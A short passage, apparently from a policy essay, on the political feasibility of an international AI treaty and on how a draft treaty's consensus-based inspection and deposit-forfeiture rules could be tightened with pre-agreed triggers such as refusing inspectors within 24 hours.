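Political support for any such treaty is uncertain. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely, but they note that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites under a 1987 treaty.

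In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council begins with the United States and China and must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Either could presumably also veto the forfeiture of a deposit if that needed the council's approval. The two countries could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a few events that would forfeit the deposit without a vote. The draft already gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council has called for an inspection. If each side could also call a fixed number of inspections on its own authority, failure to admit inspectors within 24 hours would be a trigger that both could verify.
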